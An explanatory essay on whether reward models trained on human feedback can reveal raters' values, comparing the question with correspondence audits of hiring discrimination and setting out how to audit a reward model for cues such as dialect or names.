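# Inferring the hidden values of human raters from the reward models trained on their feedback

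## What is a reward model, and what could it reveal about its raters?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good people would find that response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses earn higher scores. Few people outside the developer ever see the reward model, but Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that it deserves study in its own right because it is the most direct encoding of human values in an AI system.

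If the scores are right, they might also be evidence about the raters, the people who compared the responses. An outsider could use the scores to infer what the raters care about, perhaps including things they would not admit or have never noticed in themselves.

Suppose a user asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Two responses give the same advice in the same order, one in standard English and the other in a dialect such as African American English, and a reward model scores the dialect version lower. Does the lower score show that the raters look down on the dialect?

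### From choices to scores

Training starts from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and the rater's choice between them is the label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is only "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, but the label does not record whether the reason was the name, the fuller reply or the cautious tone.

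A reward model needs many thousands of such choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of responses released by the chip company NVIDIA. The team took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and drew the two responses to each prompt from two different language models, out of a pool of 17. Over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each pair. They marked one response as slightly better, better or much better, or rejected both, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. For each pair, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most. They discarded pairs where those three still differed widely and averaged the ratings for the others. They included tied pairs in the release but did not train the reward model on them.

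Raters work from written guidelines. NVIDIA's fill several pages and rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, with length and complexity of language far behind. NVIDIA's raters may use small grammatical errors to decide between two responses that otherwise look equal, can tick a checkbox for "awkward phrasing", and should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses.

The developer starts with a base model, a language model already trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word, and replaces its final word-prediction layer with a scoring head. In the simplest form that Liu and colleagues give, the base model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (8,192 of them for one 70-billion-parameter Llama model), and the head multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Training usually adjusts the base model along with the head. *Nemotron-Cascade*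 (2025) describes a recent reward model that started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and was trained in a single pass through pairs with human labels. Most of what such a model encodes about English and its dialects was learned before training on those labels began.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater chooses response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

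P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If A scores 3.0 and B scores 2.0, the difference is 1.0, and the model predicts that A wins 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.0 gives 88%.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. For each label, the software uses the current scores to compute the probability of the rater's choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. The software makes repeated small adjustments to the network over all the pairs to reduce the average loss, mostly by raising the scores of chosen responses and lowering those of rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence*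 (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that using the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

The 73% is also ambiguous in a way that matters for inferring raters' values. The figure would be the same whether each rater picked A about 73% of the time or 73% of raters always picked A and the rest always picked B.

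The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so their absolute level doesn't affect the predicted choice. Scores of 13.0 and 12.0 predict the same 73% as 3.0 and 2.0. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves every prediction unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, so the labels can't show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Developers set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers shifted the scores so that answers written by their own raters averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

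Different reward models score on very different scales. Christian and colleagues had ten of them score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The average score ranged from about −30 for one model to about 17 for another, and the variance ranged from less than 0.001 to about 12. A gap of 1.0 between two answers would be unremarkable for the model with the largest variance and enormous for the one with the smallest. The gap corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer only if the scores are still on the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula.

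In the deposit example, the dialect version's score of −4.0 has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The standard version of the same advice scored −3.0, and this one-point difference predicts that raters would choose standard English 73% of the time. If the dialect had been in the user's question instead, the two scores would belong to different prompts, and no rater's choice would have determined the difference between them.

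### Why go through the model at all?

Outsiders mostly cannot read the raters' labels, although doing so would be simpler than inferring values from a reward model. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and found that only Anthropic, in its early work on Claude, had published its preference data. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as Liu and colleagues' survey, that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Contracts with the firms that supply raters often forbid releasing the data by default. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on openness, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with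 training data among the most opaque areas.

Information about the raters themselves is even harder to find. Some early papers gave rough descriptions, which Chalkidis summarises as groups of 30 to 40 people, mostly under 35 and highly educated. The recent documents in the survey don't describe the raters at all.

Even if a researcher found the raters and interviewed them, people tend to shade their answers in surveys toward what sounds respectable. If an interviewer asks, "Do you think less of advice in dialect?", a rater has good reason to say no. When the same rater compares the hundredth pair of responses that day, nobody is asking about dialect, so their choices may reveal a habit that an interview would hide. This advantage is limited, though, because rating is paid work under someone else's rules, and raters may also choose what their employer seems to want.

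Reward models are often as secret as the labels used to train them. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major lab had openly released one, so the method would be most useful to somebody with inside access, such as an auditor or a regulator. The method also requires labels that come from people. Wang and colleagues note that two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 in place of human raters, and that others mix both sources. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices is poor evidence about any human rater's values.

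### What "values" can mean

Much confusion comes from using the word "values" in three senses. A reward model's values are *what the model rewards*, meaning the features that raise or lower its scores. Anyone who can run the model can measure these. A dataset's values are *what the labels favour*, which anyone with the dataset can count. The raters' values are *what the raters care about*, which neither the model nor the dataset shows directly.

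In the deposit example, the model's scores, the labels and the raters' values can differ. The model may score dialect lower even though its training data contained no dialect, so the labels favour neither version. Or the labels may count against dialect because the dialect responses in the dataset happened to come from a weaker language model and gave worse advice. In that case the raters cared about good advice, and dialect was rated lower as a side effect. The neutral term *lean* therefore refers here to a measurable, systematic difference in scores in one direction, whatever its cause.

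If the raters did mark the dialect version down for being in dialect, the reason could be a value, a bias, or both. A value is something a rater would give as a reason and stand by on reflection. For example, some raters may sincerely believe that written advice to a stranger should be in standard English. A bias is the influence of a feature that is irrelevant to what the rater is supposed to judge. A rater who means to judge only usefulness, but to whom the dialect version just feels less reliable, has a bias. The categories overlap because people can endorse their prejudices. If the guidelines ask for helpfulness, an open dislike of dialect would be a value to the rater but a bias by the guidelines' standard.

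A rater may also be following an instruction. For example, if a reward model trained on labels from NVIDIA's raters favours the shorter of two equally good responses, the most likely source is NVIDIA's rule about ties, whatever length the raters themselves prefer. OpenAI's researchers suspected something similar when InstructGPT hedged too much, because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Dialect is a less clear case. A conscientious rater could apply the rule on small grammatical errors to a dialect's grammar without having any opinion of the people who speak it, though treating that grammar as an error is arguably the rater's own judgment. The label is the same whichever of these reasons the rater had. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists whether raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open question. It also says that labs normally don't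 release the instructions, so an outsider can seldom check whether they explain a lean.

### The chain of inference

Drawing a conclusion about people from the low score requires three separate inferences: from the score to the labels, from the labels to the raters who made them, and from those raters to some wider group. Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

*From score to label.* The claim here is that the model scores dialect lower because the labels in its training data disfavored it. The main rival explanation is that the lower score comes from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of the data, and found that the differences in value-laden scores between base models persisted. The starting model may also carry traces of the choices of an entirely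 different set of raters. The Nemotron-Cascade reward model, for example, was built from an "Instruct" model that Alibaba had already tuned toward responses people like.

The inference from label to rater assumes that labels against dialect express something the raters care about. This can be wrong if the raters were following guidelines, if the responses differed in ways other than dialect, or if the raters had no opinion about dialect but still had to choose. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people sometimes answer questions without holding any view, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. They argue that such answers are common for the value judgments that matter most in training AI.

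Even if the raters did dislike dialect, the populations they seem to represent, such as Americans or young graduates, might not. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, and to save money OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by just one contractor each. To test whether the results were specific to individual raters, OpenAI's researchers split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used them to predict the choices of the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were in the training data. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other raters too, but those raters came from the same hiring pool and had passed the same screening.

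Larger datasets help with sample size, but their raters may come from several populations. In NVIDIA's data, 57% of the raters for general prompts were in the United States. For coding, 25% were in the United States and another 35% were in India and Egypt combined. Raters also contribute unequally. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in which the median rater completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249. If each comparison counts the same in training, a reward model's bias against dialect could come from a minority of very active raters.

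## How do correspondence audits detect discrimination?

Outsiders can observe the choices that employers and the raters behind a reward model make, but mostly can't observe their reasons. A correspondence audit is a field experiment that tests such choices for discrimination. Researchers send decision-makers fictitious applications that differ only in a cue, a signal of group membership such as a name, and count the replies. If applications with one kind of name get more replies, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the names influenced the decisions.

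Researchers developed correspondence audits because two easier methods had failed. One was to survey people about their attitudes toward minorities, but Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, consider such surveys unlikely to produce honest answers. The other was to compare the pay or employment of, say, Black and white workers with the same schooling and experience, and to attribute any remaining gap to discrimination. But employers see a lot about applicants that researchers' datasets leave out, so the gap could come from differences that only the employers noticed.

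### From actors to letters

In the first field experiments, in England in the late 1960s, matched pairs of actors of different races applied in person for the same jobs and housing. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke used letters instead. They answered advertisements for white-collar jobs in four areas of England where many immigrants lived, using matched letters from invented applicants. Some applicants had English names like John Robinson, and others had West Indian or Indian names such as Errol Gardiner and Santokh Singh, according to the encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*. The applicants in each pair had the same age, marital status, employers and salary, and the researchers rotated the letter styles between the groups so that a better-written letter couldn't favour either group.

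Their results came out in 1970. British-born applicants did significantly better than Asian applicants, but the difference between British-born and West Indian or Cypriot applicants could have been due to chance. Australians did as well as the British, which suggests that employers weren't simply avoiding foreigners. Researchers were still running similar experiments in Britain in 2016 and 2017, and *Racial discrimination in Britain, 1969-2017* reviews the whole series.

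American researchers kept using live testers into the 1990s, with mixed success. Two people never behave identically in an interview, however well trained, and testers who know the purpose of the study may act in ways that produce the expected result. Live testers are also expensive, so each study had only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could distort the results. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) compiles data from these studies that show how much a single pair can matter. In Denver, one pair applied for 18 jobs, of which five went to the white tester alone and none to the Black tester alone. Another pair applied for 53 jobs, of which ten went to the Black tester alone and none to the white tester alone. Written applications remove the effects of testers' behavior and motives, and researchers can send thousands of them cheaply.

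### Two large résumé experiments

The best-known correspondence audit is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They took real résumés from job websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers with ones from the other city. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. The stronger ones had somewhat more experience, fewer employment gaps, and extras such as an e-mail address or a certificate.

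The applicant's name was the cue for race. Half of the 4,870 résumés had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and half had a distinctively African-American one, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. White names therefore received 50% more callbacks, an increase about as large as eight additional years of experience would have brought.

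Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a far larger audit to test whether discrimination is spread evenly or concentrated in certain companies. They sent 83,643 applications through the hiring websites of 108 large firms, aiming for 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county, with eight applications per job. They again used names to signal race and sex, and they also varied age and, on some applications, listed pronouns or membership in an LGBTQ school club. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other features of the applications.

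That gap is 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in the earlier study. The percentage is lower partly because Kline and colleagues' applicants heard back almost three times as often, so a gap of similar size in percentage points is a smaller fraction of the contact rate. Very large firms may also discriminate less than the small employers who advertise in newspapers.

### What random assignment does

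In both experiments chance decided which application got which name. This step rules out differences in qualification as an explanation of the gap.

Every résumé can be thought of as having two callback rates, one with a white name and one with a Black name. No employer receives the same résumé under both names, since that would reveal the experiment, so researchers can't measure the effect of the name on a single application. But if they assign the names at random, the résumés in each group are a random sample of all the résumés. Each group's average callback rate then estimates the rate all the résumés would have received under that kind of name, and the difference between the two averages estimates the average effect of the name. The researchers don't need to know what makes a résumé good, because anything else that matters to employers, measured or not, is equally likely to end up in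 either group.

Anyone can check in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data that random assignment produced two similar groups of résumés. Those with white names list 7.86 years of experience on average and those with Black names 7.83, and 72% of each group have a college degree. Chance can still affect the results. With 2,435 résumés in each group, and treating callbacks as independent, chance alone would typically move the difference in callback rates by about 0.8 percentage points, but the actual difference is four times as large.

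Random assignment makes the written applications equal apart from the name, but it doesn't control for what an employer infers from that name. Most objections to correspondence audits concern those inferences.

### Names and social class

A name such as Latonya may suggest a poor family as well as a Black one. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt in 2004, and S. Michael Gaddis in 2017, documented that parents' income and education vary a good deal between distinctive names, even within one racial group. An employer who cared only about class could therefore produce a gap in callbacks between Black and white names.

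Researchers pretest names partly for this reason. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common in one group than the other in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, with 30 people per name. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American in the records but which many people don't associate with that group. Such a pretest shows that employers are likely to notice the intended cue, but it doesn't rule out that the name also signals something else.

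Bertrand and Mullainathan also tested whether employers were reacting to class, by comparing each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name. If they were, names from better-educated families should have brought more callbacks, but the correlation was weakly negative within each of four groups by race and sex. Among Black women's names, Aisha had the best-educated mothers (77% had finished high school) and the lowest callback rate, 2.2%. Latonya had the least-educated mothers (31%) and one of the highest callback rates, 9.1%. The samples were small, with about 200 résumés per female name and 70 per male name, so none of these correlations was statistically significant. Kline and colleagues, with many more applications, also found no detectable differences between names of the same race and sex.

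These checks compare Black names only with other Black names, and white names only with other white names, so they would miss a class signal that all the Black names share. Among mothers who gave their daughters the white names used in the 2004 experiment, 92% had finished high school, compared with 61% for the Black names. That 31-point gap is more than twice the 14-point gap between white and Black mothers of girls in general. The results for addresses, which Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned at random, are more reassuring. A better neighbourhood raised callbacks but helped applicants with Black names no more than those with white names. If Black names had reduced callbacks mainly by suggesting poverty, a good address should have offset some of that effect.

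### Unequal variance

Audits can mislead even if the names signal only race. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed in 1993 that an audit can find a gap when employers hold everyone to the same standard, or find no gap when employers apply different standards.

Suppose an applicant's quality is the sum of a visible part, which the résumé shows, and a hidden part, such as reliability, and employers interview anyone whose total is at least 2. The audit makes the visible part equal for everyone, say 0, so an applicant needs hidden quality of at least 2. Suppose hidden quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 1.2 in group B. The standard is then two standard deviations above average for group A, and 2.3% pass. For group B it is 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 standard deviations above average, and 4.8% pass. Group B gets about twice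 as many interviews, although the groups are equally good on average and face the same standard.

The direction depends on how good the résumés are. An applicant with a better résumé needs less hidden quality. If the résumés are good enough, employers reject only applicants whose hidden quality is especially low, and group B has more of those as well.

| Hidden quality needed to pass | Group A passes (standard deviation 1) | Group B passes (standard deviation 1.2) |
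|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 79.8% |

Unequal variance can also hide discrimination. Suppose that employers deduct 0.4 points from everyone in group B because of their group. Members of B now need a hidden quality of 2.4, which is two of their standard deviations. As a result, 2.3% of them pass, the same rate as in group A, and the audit detects no discrimination.

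A real employer who has only a résumé can't see an applicant's hidden quality. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, therefore suggests interpreting the model as describing employers' guesses about that quality. These guesses would vary more for the group whose hidden quality varies more.

Riach and Rich asked what the hidden qualities could be, and why they would count against women applying for jobs as computer analyst programmers but not as computer programmers. They considered the objection "not proven" until someone identified these qualities. It is fair to ask for an example, but the objection doesn't depend on any particular trait. Employers always have to guess something about applicants, and nobody has shown that their guesses vary equally for both groups. Heckman adds that researchers rarely report how strong their résumés are compared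 with those of real applicants, so readers can't even tell which group any bias would favor.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark found a way to estimate the difference in variance from the audit itself, provided that the résumés differ in quality. In a simplified version of Neumark's notation, the chances of a callback are:

Group A: Φ(x − c)

Group B: Φ((x + γ − c) / s)

Here x is the quality that the résumé shows, and c is the hiring standard. γ is the effect of belonging to group B (negative if employers discriminate against B), and s is the standard deviation of B's hidden quality when A's is 1. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. If all the résumés are equally good, the audit yields one callback rate per group, and many combinations of γ and s fit the two rates equally well.

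The audit can then send a second batch of résumés that are better by 0.5. In the example without discrimination, group A's rate rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, or from −2 to −1.5 in standard deviations. Group B's rises from 4.8% to 10.6%, or from −1.67 to −1.25. The same improvement moves A by 0.5 and B by only 0.42, so s = 0.5/0.42 ≈ 1.2. Multiplying B's starting point of −1.67 by 1.2 gives −2, the same as A's, so γ is 0 and the gap came entirely from the difference in variance.

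In the example with the hidden penalty, both groups start at 2.3%, but the better résumés raise A to 6.7% and B only to 5.7%. B has again moved by 0.42, from −2 to −1.58, so s is again 1.2. Multiplying B's starting point of −2 by 1.2 gives −2.4, which is 0.4 below A's. This gap is the penalty that the plain comparison missed.

The calculation assumes that employers value a better résumé equally whichever group the applicant belongs to. If employers suspect that Black applicants received their honours too easily, for example, the assumption fails and this suspicion shows up in the estimate as a difference in variance. Neumark partly guards against this by using several qualifications at once. If only the variance differs, experience, honours and language skills should all give the same ratio. The method also requires assuming a shape for the hidden distribution, which Neumark takes to be normal.

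Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied the quality of their résumés for other reasons, so Neumark could apply the correction to their data. The ratios for the different qualifications were consistent with one another. The estimated standard deviation was 15% to 37% larger for Black applicants, depending on the specification, though the data could not rule out that it was equal. An ordinary analysis finds that a Black name lowers the chance of a callback by 3.0 points. In the corrected analysis, employers' lower valuation of Black applicants reduces that chance by 5.4 to 8.6 points, and the larger variance partly offsets this. Discrimination was therefore probably worse than the raw gap suggests, but the corrected estimates are much less precise. Their standard errors are about 4 points, compared with under 1 in the ordinary analysis, and the smallest estimate is not statistically significant.

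*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to ten studies with suitable data. The four housing studies still showed discrimination. In the six labour market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some estimates may have lost significance because the correction widens the margins of error, not because there was no discrimination. Still, the evidence from hiring is less uniform than the published gaps suggest. Most audits use résumés of a single quality, so their results cannot be corrected afterwards.

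### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat equally qualified applicants differently. In Gary Becker's theory of taste-based discrimination, developed in the 1950s, the employer dislikes dealing with a group, or caters to customers or staff who do, and accepts a cost to avoid that group. In statistical discrimination, the employer has no such dislike but uses group membership to guess at what the résumé leaves out. If the employer believes one group is less reliable on average, an applicant from that group starts at a disadvantage.

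In Neumark's model, an audit measures the sum of the penalty γ and the difference in expected hidden quality, and no comparison of callback rates can separate them. The correction for unequal variance doesn't separate them either, because it adjusts for how much employers' guesses vary but not for their average.

Researchers have looked for indirect evidence in how the callback gap varies. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a stronger résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Neither theory predicts this in its usual form. An employer who used race to fill in missing information should rely on it less when the résumé supplies more, and an employer with a distaste for Black workers should lose more by turning down better ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers stop reading a résumé when they see a Black name,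 so they never see the qualifications. Neumark's analysis offers another possible explanation: a larger variance for Black applicants would also make their visible qualifications count for less.

Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps in industries where jobs involve more social interaction, which fits the idea that employers cater to prejudiced customers. They found smaller gaps at more profitable firms, as Becker's theory predicts. Both patterns are correlations across companies, so they are much weaker evidence than the randomised gap.

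American employment law forbids treating an applicant worse because of race, whether the employer acts from dislike or from a belief about group averages, and Kline and colleagues set out to measure such treatment "however motivated". The motive still matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the employer thinks of the group. Better information might correct a mistaken belief about reliability, but it probably wouldn't remove a dislike.

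### Can race be varied on its own?

In a 2019 article on the dangers of counterfactual thinking about racial discrimination, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the basic design of audits. Kohler-Hausmann argues that they treat race like a drug in a clinical trial, which an experimenter can give to a person while everything else stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann instead sees race as a social category made up of the meanings and unequal relations that a society attaches to people. On this view, neighbourhood, schooling, speech and names are part of how the category works, so holding all of them fixed leaves out much of what race is. Deciding which differences to hold fixed already requires a view about what race is and why it is wrong to treat people differently because of it.

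Audit designers had faced a practical version of this problem long before. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, matched its testers on height, weight and general appearance, and criticised the earlier British studies for not doing so. Riach and Rich replied that Bengalis are on average smaller and lighter than the English, so a pair of equal size would represent neither group well. They thought researchers should match testers on what makes someone productive and let every trait that distinguishes the groups vary. The two sides disagreed about which traits are part of race, and data on callbacks could not settle that question.

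Defenders of audits can reply with a narrower claim, that an experimenter can vary a name and the effect of the name on callbacks is well defined whatever race turns out to be. Bertrand and Mullainathan take this position in a footnote, describing their results as strictly about the "racial soundingness of names". Calling the result racial discrimination requires a further argument that employers read the name as a sign of race and that responding to it in this way wrongs the applicant. Most people will find that argument easy to make for names like Lakisha and Jamal, but it is harder for a cue like dialect, which both signals the group and affects how well a text communicates.

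### What an audit can establish

A well-run audit supports the claim that, on average, the decision-makers in the sample treated otherwise identical applications differently because of the cue. The sample is usually narrow. Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit covers newspaper advertisements for four types of job in two cities and stops at the callback, so it doesn't measure who would have been hired or at what wage. Fictitious applicants also can't find work through friends and relatives, as real people do. Heckman argues that audits measure discrimination by the average firm, but real applicants may be able to avoid the firms that discriminate most, in which case the average overstates how much discrimination harms them.

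Audits also detect only the effects of the cue they vary. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a screening program that deletes names and pronouns before it scores an application. An audit that changed only names would correctly show that they had no effect, even if the program responded to other signs of race or sex in the text.

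An average can hide differences between employers. In Kline and colleagues' study, employers contacted men and women at nearly equal rates overall because some firms favoured men, others favoured women, and the two roughly cancelled out. The racial gap was concentrated, with the most discriminatory fifth of firms accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues could detect these differences only because they had sent each firm up to 1,000 applications. Even then, they could identify just 23 of the 108 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that allows about one in twenty such identifications to be wrong.

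The evidence is much weaker below the level of the firm. Kline and colleagues could show only that at least 20% of the jobs at those 23 firms involved discrimination, not how many of the managers treated everyone alike. A manager who calls Emily but not Lakisha may have disliked Lakisha's name, guessed something about her from it, or preferred Emily's résumé. An audit that sends one or two applications per name can't distinguish these explanations.

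## How would a correspondence audit of a reward model work?

An audit of employers can only estimate a cue's average effect, because no employer sees the same résumé under two names. A reward model keeps no memory of the texts it has scored, so an auditor can have it score both versions of every text and measure the effect on each one. Most of the design carries over part by part:

| Audit of employers | Audit of a reward model |
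|---|---|
| Employer | Reward model |
| Job advertisement | Prompt |
| Application | Response |
| Cue, such as the name on a résumé | Cue, such as a name, a dialect or a statement of identity |
| Callback (yes or no) | Score (a number) |
| Gap in callback rates | Average difference in scores |
| Sample of employers | Set of separately trained reward models |
| The employer's own behaviour is in question | No counterpart: the raters take no part in the audit |

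An audit of employers directly tests the people researchers want to learn about. In an audit of a reward model, the model scores the test texts, but researchers want to learn about the raters, who finished their work earlier and never see those texts. On its own, the audit can therefore show only that the model is biased.

Showing the test texts to people partly fills this gap. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon. For each feature, people judged 100 of the pairs, and the researchers measured how often the model disagreed with the majority. This comparison shows whether people in general share the model's preference, but these people are not the raters whose labels trained the model.

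### Running the test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model scores text lower for being in African American English. The dialect is the cue, and the auditor needs templates, which are texts that stay the same except for the cue.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used question templates to audit the language model Claude 2.0. They used a language model to generate decisions, such as granting a loan or a visa, and turn each into a question with blanks for a person's age, race and gender. They read all 96 templates and kept 70, dropping, for example, those where a "yes" would not clearly benefit the person. Filling in the blanks with every combination gave 9,450 questions.

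For a reward model, each template is a prompt with a response, such as advice about a deposit, a recipe or a letter to a school. The templates should vary because dialect might lower a response's score more in a formal letter than in a recipe. The auditor writes each response in both versions, leaves the prompt unchanged and has the model score the versions separately. The auditor then subtracts one score from the other and averages the differences over all the templates.

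Audits of chatbots need many repetitions because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) combined 42 templates with 40 names and asked each question 100 times, for 168,000 responses. A standard reward model gives the same text the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the auditor can write more templates instead of repeating questions.

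### Score gap and win rate

For template i, with prompt x, let the difference between version A and version B of the response be

d(i) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The score gap is the average of these differences over all templates. The win rate of A is the share of templates in which d(i) is above zero.

Suppose the standard English version scores exactly 0.2 higher than the dialect version in every template. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose standard English about 55% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55. But the win rate, the share of templates in which standard English scores higher, is 100%. A reader who saw only the win rate would greatly overestimate how strongly the reward model favors standard English.

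The two measures can even point in opposite directions:

| Differences in ten templates | Score gap | Win rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 in all ten | +0.2 | 100% |
| +0.1 in nine, −2.0 in one | −0.11 | 90% |
| +2.0 in five, −2.0 in five | 0 | 50% |

In the second row, the model scores A slightly higher almost everywhere but much lower in one kind of text. In the third row, the cue has a large effect in every template, but neither measure shows it. An auditor should therefore report both measures and look at the individual differences.

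Near-total win rates occur in practice. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer. One model, trained on votes from a legal advice forum, preferred the woman's version about 90% of the time. They then put the two sentences in front of different answers, one of which forum users had preferred. Without the added sentences, the model picked the preferred answer 79% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 9 points when the woman's sentence was on the worse answer and rose by 6 when it was on the better one, so the quality of the answers usually outweighed the preference for the woman's sentence.

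Converting a score gap of 0.2 into a 55% choice rate assumes that the scores are still on the Bradley-Terry scale. An auditor can check this with pairs for which the better response is known. *WildReward* (2026) describes fitting two numbers, a and b, on half of a set of such pairs, so that σ(a × gap + b) matches how often the higher-scoring response is the better one, and then testing the fit on the other half. If a were 0.5 and b were 0, a gap of 0.2 would predict a choice rate of only 52.5%.

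### Comparing models with different scales

Because reward models score on different scales, researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation of the model's scores, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) do in *RATE*. A gap of 0.2 is 0.4 standard deviations for a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, while a gap of 1.0 is 0.1 standard deviations for a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 10.

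The result depends on which scores go into the standard deviation. If the auditor pools scores from many prompts, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores inflates the standard deviation and makes the gap look smaller. Using the standard deviation among different responses to the same prompt is safer.

### How much evidence is there?

An auditor who fills 50 templates with 40 pairs of names has 2,000 comparisons, but they are not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the model favours white names in a cover letter, it will probably do so for most of the 40 pairs. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey research for how much this matters. With m comparisons per template and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

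1 + ρ(m − 1)

With m = 40 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 20.5, so the 2,000 comparisons provide about as much information as 98 independent ones. The effect is also large in real tests. Miller (2024) reanalysed a reading test that asks several questions about each passage in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

A simple remedy is to average the differences within each template and treat the template averages as the data. Tamkin and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same estimates and error bars as a more complex statistical model. Adding templates then helps more than adding names. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that error bars that allow for grouping become unreliable when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

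An auditor who tests one reward model with thousands of templates has still studied only one model. Kline and colleagues likewise needed many firms, not just many applications per firm, to describe large employers in general. Models can differ widely. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 language models on the same cases. The share of responses giving the same white male patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, while none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

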